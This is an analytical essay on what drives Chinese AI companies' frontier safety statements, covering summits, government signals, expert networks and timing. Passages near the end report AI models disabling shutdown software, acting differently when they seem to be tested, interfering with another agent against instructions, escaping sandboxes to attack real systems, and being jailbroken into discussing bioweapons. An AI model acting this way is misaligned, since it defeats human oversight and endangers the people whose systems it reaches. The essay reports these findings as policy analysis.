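On Friday, 7 February 2025, the British government added four companies to the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The Paris summit began the following Monday, which was also the deadline for publishing a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI may have agreed to the text some time earlier. But a company that expected anyone to enforce the deadline would be unlikely to join three days before it, so the two probably wanted to be listed while the summit had the industry's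 attention.

MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the AIIA pledge six weeks earlier, so they fit Singer's pattern, in which a domestic version comes before the international one. Zhipu does not, because it signed at Seoul seven months before it joined the AIIA pledge. But if the AIIA pledge had made the Seoul commitments acceptable, its other 14 signers could have signed those too, and none did.

The list then stopped growing. As of June 2026, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had last been changed on 7 February 2025, according to its update log, so neither the Paris summit itself nor the New Delhi summit of February 2026 had added a Chinese name. The new Chinese participants in Paris were universities and state-backed institutes, which launched CnAISDA on the sidelines. Two weeks before Paris, Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign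 there and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts.

Singer also reported that the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies about signing before the summit, and that the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". But he did not name the companies or describe their answers, so they may have lacked interest, permission or time.

Permission may have been the problem. The Chinese government stayed out of the Seoul texts, and Chinese authorities tend to dislike petitions and demands. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security made the latter point about Chinese signatories of a 2023 statement on AI risk. He said he "wouldn't be surprised" if they had cleared it with officials first, according to *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023).

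This explanation fits Alibaba and Tencent less well. Both had been able to attend Bletchley, and both had invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, which signed. For these two, lack of interest seems somewhat more likely than lack of permission. They already had customers and a reputation abroad, and a published red line could have constrained their releases. DeepSeek was little known in May 2024, and the organisers may never have contacted it.

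### Western frameworks as templates

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most of them work the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons, and tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release and better protect the model's weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. They most often cover biological weapons,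 cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

A Chinese company could copy most of this with little effort. It could also copy a company outside the United States, since Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks too. CAICT pointed Chinese companies towards OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents when it asked for reports on the AIIA pledge. Governments are giving the template more weight by including such frameworks in the reporting requirements of new laws, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

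The template's approach to weight security suits Chinese developers badly. Eleven of the twelve policies include measures to stop outsiders from obtaining the model's weights, but most Chinese companies publish theirs. Theft protection still makes sense before a company decides whether to release a model. Once the weights are public, the company cannot add safeguards, so it would need to put more effort into the release decision.

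### Signatures without frameworks

The Chinese signatories' conduct after signing weakens the case that summits and Western frameworks drive their safety statements. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of them had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy".

The Paris deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish frameworks. In March 2025, a month after it passed, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven signatories with a framework, although xAI's was a draft. By December, only Nvidia had joined them. The table uses METR's December list and groups the signatories by headquarters location.

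| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM | Inflection AI |
| Other countries outside China | 6 | 3 (Cohere, G42, Naver) | Samsung | Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The Chinese signatories have the worst record of the three groups, but three companies are a small sample. If each had the same 50% chance of publishing as the signatories in the middle row, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of them published. Mistral, a French company subject to the EU's AI Act, had not published a framework either.

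A company can also publish a framework without keeping the commitments. Only six of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting both deployment and development, as the fourth step requires. They are the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the first four of these companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

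Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the October 2025 judgement still held for it. The evidence for MiniMax and 01.AI is older. METR had found no framework from either by December 2025, and AI Agent Index's *MiniMax Agent*, an entry in a database hosted at MIT, also lists none for MiniMax.

Published test results show a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis, whose October 2026 count covered Z.ai and MiniMax, found safety results available at or before launch for only nine of 857 Chinese model releases. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies,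 and Chinese companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

Signing at Seoul has not clearly set Z.ai apart from its Chinese competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba, which never signed. They criticized Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek alike for "complete passivity" in deferring entirely to government guidance. But Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers. It seems willing to respond to foreigners when doing so takes little effort.

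Official rules may also limit what Z.ai can publish. It once kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which it said were already public. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, it later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state databases. This is not necessarily a breach of the Seoul commitments, which let companies withhold sensitive details from the public and share them only with their governments. But it suggests that whether a Chinese company can keep a promise of transparency to foreigners depends on officials at home.

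DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, yet its policy of December 2026 comes closer to what they require than anything known from the three Chinese signatories. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website does not extend to publishing its weights. The report also says that DeepSeek will test candidates for download with its online protections switched off, since people running the weights elsewhere would not have them. The Seoul commitments go further in one respect, because they cover whether a company should develop a model as well as how it releases one.

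This counts somewhat against the view that summits drive the statements, but it fits the view that Western frameworks do. Three of DeepSeek's four areas also appear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which follows the EU Code of Practice. DeepSeek's conditions depend on how its models compare with competitors', much as some Western pause pledges now do. If DeepSeek was copying, it copied the looser Western practice of 2026 rather than the unconditional promise Zhipu made in Seoul.

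## The case that Chinese experts carry foreign ideas into official channels

A think tank under a Chinese ministry organised the AIIA pledge, but Singer concluded from similarities between the texts, including some identical language, that the Seoul commitments probably inspired it directly. On the third explanation, this mixture is normal because Chinese experts recast foreign ideas in language that officials can accept before a state-linked body asks companies to sign. Companies that sign are following a cue from Beijing, but much of what they promise came from foreign scientists, laboratories and governments.

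### How an idea changes on the way

Singer's point about "Party-speak" is that an idea needs Chinese roots to be legitimate, which explains why someone would rewrite a text that was ready to sign. His main example is Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing treats as complementary to the Bletchley Declaration that China signed two weeks later. The Initiative made it easier for China to sign the Declaration. The example is weaker evidence that the Initiative drew on foreign ideas, although Chinese diplomats may have seen drafts of the Declaration before Xi spoke.

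The AIIA's drafters changed the substance as well as the vocabulary. They left out the Seoul thresholds and added fuller requirements on protecting data and critical infrastructure. They also added a line about open-source projects, an area where Chinese developers are especially competitive.

Chinese experts can also change the venue for a foreign idea. Concordia AI reported that in November 2025 an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, a state-backed Chinese event, proposed a UN-centred framework for managing frontier AI risk. Western companies wrote the first frameworks of this kind, but Beijing has traditionally preferred to discuss AI at the UN.

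Some expert texts contain little that looks foreign. Sixteen Chinese scientific associations issued a joint initiative on AI governance in April 2026. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) highlights the initiative's themes of people-centred AI, the public good and guarding against risks. All three could have come from Xi's own initiative, so a text does not show foreign influence just because scientists wrote it.

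### The people who carry the ideas

A few people appear again and again in both foreign and official settings:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.
- Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.
- Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Zhou Bowen leads Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that tests models for dangerous abilities.
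- Wei Kai works at CAICT.
- Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise with bases in Beijing and Singapore.

All of them except Tse help to lead CnAISDA.

Yao is also a convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. In March 2024, two months before companies promised thresholds at Seoul, participants at the Beijing meeting proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a list of research priorities for AI safety, has a 14-member steering committee that includes Yao, Xue, Zhou, Tse and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading Western developers set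 up, are also members. Members contribute as individuals, so their agreement does not bind Beijing.

Concordia AI brings many of these people together. Bengio, Xue and Zhou all spoke at its forum during the 2026 World AI Conference. It runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models, and in May 2026 it announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Much of what English readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from its newsletter. Concordia AI has an interest in this kind of exchange succeeding, so its judgements about how seriously China takes frontier risk deserve some caution.

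It is harder to show that officials listen. Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in June 2025 that a recent speech by Xi suggested the CnAISDA group might be influencing China's leaders. Experts also have some direct contact with officials. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo, discussed loss of control around the 2025 World AI Conference. Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born AI pioneer, met officials privately around the same time. His meetings slightly weaken the third explanation, because officials who can question Hinton themselves have less need of a Chinese intermediary.

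Some experts also work on content safety, the older kind of AI safety. China Media Project points out that two scientists who wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also had input into the CAC's content-safety standards. Such experts might bring concerns about frontier risk into official standards, or they might lend international respectability to political censorship.

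### How the experts built CnAISDA

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA back to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The subject became more respectable in China in 2023 because prominent Chinese figures signed an American non-profit's statement on the risk of extinction from AI and others attended the Bletchley summit. After Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, the Chinese experts wanted a body that could talk to those institutes and still fit into domestic politics.

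They also had a practical reason. The foreign institutes were forming an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as an attempt to win a seat. The association launched at the Paris summit, where Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led an official delegation that kept a low profile, according to an attendee's account in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The experts could therefore present something resembling a national institute without the government having to announce one.

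CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its Chinese name means "network". France and Canada organised their institutes in a similar way. In China, this structure spared the government from choosing between rival bodies. Tsinghua is the hub, and CnAISDA uses the university's address and telephone number.

The association can represent China in talks with foreign institutes, advise the government and bring experts together. In July 2026, for example, it organised a closed-door evening in Shanghai on frontier safety and critical infrastructure, with evaluation and standards on the agenda, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). It cannot give companies orders, and when Elmgren and colleagues examined it in October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.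 The lack of a Chinese website suggests that persuading Chinese developers was not its main purpose. In March 2025 the United States put one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid conversation, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to discourage exchange with foreign institutes.

CnAISDA's founders went further than the signers of the AIIA pledge, asking in their launch document for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. But CnAISDA was not responsible for the pledge, because CAICT announced it two months before the association existed. At most, people who later joined CnAISDA influenced the pledge informally.

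### A worked example from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version a year later. The method resembles that of Western safety frameworks. The second version sets red and yellow lines for each dangerous area, including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. Test results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines what the developer may do with it.

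The laboratory applied the first version to a range of Chinese and foreign models and published the results as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical evaluations. The laboratory also used Inspect, evaluation software written by Britain's AI Security Institute. Using Inspect is stronger evidence of foreign influence than shared vocabulary, because the software has a known origin. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the evaluations were converging with American and British ones in both the risks studied and the methods. According to Elmgren and colleagues, Chinese evaluators had previously done little testing for strategic deception or for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

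After the launch, the laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which added 17 difficult scenarios to its test of autonomous cyberattacks and introduced a method for patching vulnerabilities automatically.

Z.ai is the clearest example of a company using the framework. Three of its staff worked with five people from Concordia AI on a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November. They needed a companion because the original safeguards for yellow-zone models assume that the developer can still check users' identities, filter what they type and monitor how they use the model.

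Tse and colleagues therefore change the procedure in three ways:

1. Developers test for what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by training it further, as well as for what the released version does.
2. They set the danger threshold lower than they would for a closed model with the same abilities.
3. They choose a form of release to suit the zone. A green model can have its weights published, a yellow one needs a staged or restricted release, and a red one waits.

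They cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The companion's sources illustrate the third explanation well. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's Governance Framework alongside the EU Code of Practice, Britain's AI Security Institute and Meta's safety framework. But they address their recommendations to developers in general and do not present them as Z.ai policy. They also ask developers to judge whether the danger from a release exceeds what society can absorb at the time. This seems sensible, since good defences reduce the harm a model can cause, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that a company had broken such a rule.

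DeepSeek may also have used the Shanghai framework. Its December 2026 policy covers much the same dangers, but Western companies use similar categories, so the overlap doesn't show that DeepSeek drew on the framework. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company attributes its red lines mainly to expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. This is roughly consistent with expert networks having influenced the policy, although DeepSeek may have meant foreign experts. The same article gives a compatible explanation, presenting the policy as a direct consequence of new thinking in China, including TC260's warning in version 3.0 of its framework that powerful models might resist being switched off.

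### Companies help to write the signals

Influence also runs from companies to the state. In May 2026 TC260 released guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Tsinghua helped draft (Jiang and Shi, 2026, *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*). The drafters wrote that leadership over AI applications "belongs to humans" and that people should be able to intervene at key stages. If DeepSeek now promises to keep its systems under human control, it is partly following guidelines it helped draft.

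Before these guidelines, TC260 had already gathered opinions across the AI community for the first Governance Framework. Geopolitechs attributes this consultation to a wish for a practical text that industry would accept. Companies have commercial reasons to take part. For example, the May guidelines encourage an open-source ecosystem, which suits drafters that publish their models' weights.

Taking part in drafting is not enough to show that companies write the official signals they then follow. TC260 issues the final text, and Jiang and Shi do not identify who wrote which clause, so a listed company may have drafted whole passages or only attended meetings. The May guidelines are also mostly about everyday harms such as job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots and misleading recommendations. In Jiang and Shi's account, they mention neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks. DeepSeek's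 part in drafting them is good evidence that it has access to officials, but not that it shaped official views on frontier risk.

### What would count against this explanation

A text that expresses foreign concepts in official vocabulary fits the third explanation almost by definition. Most of the recent Chinese documents on frontier risk do this, so another example adds little. Better support would be evidence that particular people carried particular ideas into official channels. That evidence is good for the Shanghai framework, whose authors, tools and references are all known, and much weaker for the AIIA pledge.

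The main difficulty for this case is that CAICT's staff read foreign documents themselves, as their request for progress reports from the signers showed. If early drafts of the pledge revealed that CAICT had adapted the Seoul text without outside advice, independent experts would not be needed to explain how its ideas reached the pledge. Singer's evidence is the resemblance between the two texts, which would be the same whether or not outside experts had advised CAICT. One could count CAICT's staff as experts, since they work at a think tank, but then "experts carry ideas to officials" would sometimes mean only that officials read foreign documents themselves.

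Zhipu's signature at Seoul also counts against the explanation, because the company accepted a foreign text directly. Chinese scientists had already endorsed red lines in Beijing that March, which may have made the subject less risky for a Chinese company, but there is no evidence that Zhipu took this into account.

The third explanation is most clearly limited on content safety. China's most detailed rules on what models may output owe little to foreign summits, and contact with foreign safety researchers has not displaced them. China Media Project notes that Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, but when the project's researchers asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model about democratisation in Taiwan, they got the answer that no such process had taken place. The explanation can therefore account at most for what Chinese companies say about frontier risk.

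Supporters of the Beijing explanation can accept that the ideas came from abroad and that experts translated them, and still argue that companies sign only when an official sponsor asks. The record of group pledges supports this argument. Neither the International Dialogues nor CnAISDA's launch produced a list of company signatures, whereas CAICT gathered seventeen at once. The AIIA can also offer companies official ties that an expert network cannot. A former vice minister of industry chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a serving MIIT official attended its February 2026 meeting, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a European report on Chinese standards.

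The reply is weaker for documents that companies write individually. Z.ai worked on the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, not with a ministry, and DeepSeek's policy has no known official sponsor. But Z.ai may be unusually willing to work with outsiders.

The experts' influence also depends on official sponsorship. If Beijing decided that global AI safety discussions were no longer worth joining, Yao and Xue might remain just as worried about frontier risk, but they would probably find it harder to get an official text for companies to sign.

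## Timing: what the statements followed

Companies' safety statements should come soon after Party signals if they follow Beijing, and around summits if they follow the summits. The table lists the main events from Xi's initiative of October 2023 to DeepSeek's policy of December 2026. For each company statement, the last two columns give the number of days since the latest Party signal and since the opening of the latest summit.

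| Date | Event | Days since last signal | Days since last summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Signal: Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | | |
| 1 Nov 2023 | Summit: Bletchley Park | | |
| 21 May 2024 | Summit: Seoul | | |
| 21 May 2024 | Company: Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments | 216 | 0 |
| 18 Jul 2024 | Signal: Third Plenum ends | | |
| 9 Sep 2024 | Signal: Governance Framework 1.0 | | |
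| 24 Dec 2024 | Company: seventeen sign the AIIA pledge | 106 | 217 |
| 7 Feb 2025 | Company: MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul list | 151 | 262 (3 before Paris) |
| 10 Feb 2025 | Summit: Paris | | |
| 25 Apr 2025 | Signal: Politburo study session on AI | | |
| 15 Sep 2025 | Signal: Governance Framework 2.0 | | |
| 17 Sep 2025 | Company: DeepSeek paper on risks of its open models | 2 | 219 |
| 16 Feb 2026 | Summit: New Delhi | | |
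| 17 Jul 2026 | Signal: Xi at the World AI Conference | | |
| Aug 2026 | Company: Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 after a security review | 15–45 | 166–196 |
| by 23 Sep 2026 | Signal: Governance Framework 3.0 | | |
| about 17 Oct 2026 | Signal: Commerce Ministry's draft export ban on AI hacking tools | | |
| 24 Oct 2026 | Company: Moonshot limits Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 7 | 250 |
| 4 Nov 2026 | Company: Tencent limits Hy4 | about 18 | 261 |
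| 16 Nov 2026 | Company: Alibaba limits Qwen4-Max | about 30 | 273 |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Company: DeepSeek's release policy | about 47 | 290 |

The table omits speeches, share-listing documents and replies to incidents because an organiser, a share sale or an accident usually sets their dates. It also omits the July 2025 renewal of the AIIA pledge, for which CAICT listed no company signatures. Two of the signals have approximate dates. TC260 probably published version 3.0 between 14 and 23 September, since a mid-month CNA report still described version 2.0 as the newer one. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, published on 24 October, placed the export draft in the previous week.

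### How often chance produces a short lag

A statement made within 60 days after a signal or summit can look like a response to it by chance. If there were ten such events with non-overlapping 60-day windows, the windows would cover 600 of the roughly 1,140 days between October 2023 and December 2026, so a company that picked its date at random would land in one about half the time.

Some of the windows for the table's twelve signals and summits overlap, and together they cover 617 of 1,143 days, or 54%. Seven of the nine company statements fall inside a window, compared with about five expected by chance. If the nine dates were random, seven or more would fall inside a window about 14% of the time. Even that overstates the evidence, because the five statements from August 2026 onwards probably have common causes. If those five count as one episode, three of five statements fall inside a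 window, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

The choice of signals also matters a lot, because someone looking for an official document behind a company's statement will usually find one. The table omits Ding Xuexiang's speech in Davos on 21 January 2025 and a May 2026 policy in which the CAC, the state planning commission and MIIT named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Adding both would raise the coverage to about 60%. Counting MiniMax and 01.AI as responding to Paris also requires accepting statements made shortly before a summit, and a 30-day window before each summit would bring the coverage to about two-thirds.

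Summits are rarer, so closeness to a summit is somewhat better evidence. Their windows cover 21% of the period, against 37% for the signals.

The statement that came soonest after a signal almost certainly did so by coincidence. In September 2025 DeepSeek warned in a paper that sharing open models "introduces potential risks of misuse" and advised developers who use them to adopt risk controls. The news site tech360.tv reported this next to TC260's warning, issued the same Monday, that flaws in open models could spread to products built on them. But DeepSeek's paper appeared in Nature, where peer review takes months, so its researchers must have written most of it well before TC260 issued its warning.

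Dates can still rule out some causes. A company cannot respond to a signal that officials have not yet sent, unless it has advance notice. An event that happened after a model was trained cannot have changed how the company trained it. And if no statements follow a strong signal or a summit, that counts against it as a cause.

### Seoul, the AIIA pledge and Paris

When Zhipu signed at Seoul, the latest signal in the table was seven months old, and the Third Plenum would not end for another 58 days. The timing supports the summit explanation more clearly here than in any other case.

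The AIIA pledge was signed 217 days after Seoul, 159 days after the plenum and 106 days after version 1.0 of the Governance Framework, so it falls outside every 60-day window. An alliance needs time to draft a text and collect seventeen signatures, so the pledge could still be a response to any of the three. The third explanation, in which experts rework foreign ideas for officials, predicts a long lag but not how long, so almost no date would count against it. The pledge also came 48 days before Paris, so it could be described as preparation for that summit. CAICT's role in organising the pledge matters much more here than the date.

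MiniMax and 01.AI are easier to interpret. They added their names to the Seoul list three days before the Paris summit and 151 days after the latest signal in the table. Counting Ding's speech at Davos as a signal would shorten the 151 days to 17, but nobody there offered companies a text to sign, and the list the two joined was foreign and already nine months old. The summit better explains why they joined that week. The OECD also launched a tool for reporting on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers on the day they joined, and the five early participants that MLex named were all American.

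### When a signal or a summit produced nothing

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a company staying silent after a signal. In December 2025, about eleven weeks after version 2.0 of the Governance Framework, it released its V3.2 model, which it said came close to the best American models. *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation.

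DeepSeek may have run tests and kept them private. In the week of version 2.0, a person familiar with the matter said the company evaluated its models internally for frontier risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025). If so, the signal may have led to testing even though it did not lead to a statement.

The New Delhi summit is similar evidence against the summit explanation, since no Chinese company joined the Seoul list there. Under each explanation, then, companies should have responded to at least one important event that they seem to have ignored.

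In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several launched major products once the rules took effect that August. They moved together because the CAC could stop them from launching. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Governance Framework could not block launches, and no comparable burst of company statements followed either version.

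### July to September 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July. The conference is both an international gathering and the setting for a Party signal, so a company statement soon afterwards would fit either explanation.

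Several models misbehaved that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for forensic work. By August, Kimi K3 had also got around the limits of a test environment. (CNA describes this as a UK AI Security Institute sandbox, while The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue* credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American group.)

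Chinese officials raised the subject before American executives called for a slower pace. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that get around sandboxes and attack real production systems. This is close to what had happened to Hugging Face.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call on 12 September. Global Times responded the next day with an editorial on Anthropic's "Cold War playbook". On the 14th, China Daily published its own attack and the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering". But on the 13th China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. Within about ten days TC260 published version 3.0, in Chinese and English. In it, TC260 warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and called for vigilance about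 whether this could exceed human control.

These messages conflict less than they seem to, because state media objected to a slowdown that three American companies would organise without China, while the security minister and TC260 warned about AI's dangers. A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that it was acceptable to describe a danger but not to propose a pause.

Late in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke, in a column carried by The Korea Times, doubts that it will achieve much. Her reasons are that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 balloon crisis, and that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. The agreement was between governments and included no text for companies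 to sign. No other summit in the Bletchley series took place between the New Delhi summit in February and DeepSeek's policy in December.

Moonshot's first safety statement of the autumn shows that timing alone can be misleading. Mindgard, which tests AI systems for security flaws, told Moonshot on 27 July that it had got around the safeguards of two Kimi models, which then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard did not establish whether the models' answers would work in practice. It sent more details about a week later and published a report on 12 September. According to 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a Bulgarian article based on the BBC's reporting, Moonshot asked Mindgard for more information only after the BBC requested comment. By 30 September, Moonshot had begun an internal review and told the BBC that it welcomed independent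 assessment.

That was about a week or two after version 3.0 and a few days after the Trump–Xi agreement. The immediate cause was a journalist's question, 65 days after Moonshot first heard about the problem, though an observer with only the dates might credit version 3.0 or the agreement.

### Four companies in six weeks

Up to this point, the largest Chinese developers had mostly described their safety work in general terms. Mint summarised their positions on 30 September. DeepSeek said that it ran safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, Alibaba listed principles such as reliability and human oversight, and Tencent had a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. Mint mentioned no case of a company deliberately weakening a model. Over the next ten weeks, four companies went further:

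- On 24 October, Moonshot said that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the improvement in hacking ability without reversing it.
- On 4 November, Tencent said that it had trained Hy4 only on defensive cybersecurity material. It left out content on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.
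- On 16 November, Alibaba made a similar claim about Qwen4-Max and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody had independently verified the results.
- On Thursday 3 December, DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights. It did not withhold any particular model, as Exame points out.

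The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* links these limits to a series of government signals. The main one is the Commerce Ministry's draft, which would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". In early November, an official at the state planning commission said China was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

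The draft gives companies a concrete reason to act. Anyone abroad can download open weights, so publishing a model with strong hacking skills could look much like exporting a hacking tool. The draft also involves a motive other than frontier risk. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets that it should control.

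But the draft came too late to explain how Moonshot trained its model. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the ministry published the draft. By then it had filtered the training data, trained the model and compared it with a version that lacked the measures, which likely took weeks at least. Tencent's announcement came about 18 days after the draft and Alibaba's about 30, so the objection is slightly weaker for them. The companies could have had advance notice of the draft. Reports had placed Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in talks with the ministry about export controls, though not Moonshot or Tencent. The draft more plausibly influenced what the companies chose to announce, and how prominently.

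A company can decide much later whether to publish a model's weights, so the draft could easily have affected Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private. But Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before any such draft existed, and closed models are easier to charge for. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that the company plans to release smaller Qwen4 models for download.

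Earlier signals could still have caused the training decisions. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3. If it decided to filter the data in that interval, it did so after Xi's speech and possibly after Wang's warning. The decision would also have come after the attack on Hugging Face, and after Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities. The timing therefore also fits a foreign influence, though that influence would be the conduct of American laboratories rather than a summit.

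DeepSeek had more time to write a policy in response to either the export draft or version 3.0, since its policy came about 47 days after the first and at least 71 days after the second. By then three large competitors had also announced limits, the first of them 40 days earlier. If companies copy each other, one outside cause is enough to start a series of announcements, and the later dates are very weak evidence about the influence of Beijing or foreign summits.

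Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with roots at Tsinghua University, also tested DeepSeek's own model in this period, running 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 4 and 25 October. In 39% of tests where the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The figure fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another task, it stopped a different agent's program to free memory despite being told not to interfere. It was safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several tests, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

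DeepSeek's policy, which covers loss of human control among other dangers, came 37 days after news of these results. In November, Global Times interviewed Fangcun's chief executive and chief scientist at length. The chief executive stressed that the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. Global Times had attacked Anthropic's warnings in September, but it covered this criticism of a Chinese model sympathetically.

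### Did companies speak because their models had become dangerous?

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested another reason for the earlier silence. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". If he is right, companies speak when their own models start to worry them. The statements of late 2026 would have come close together because several Chinese models became capable at about the same time, regardless of what officials or foreigners were saying.

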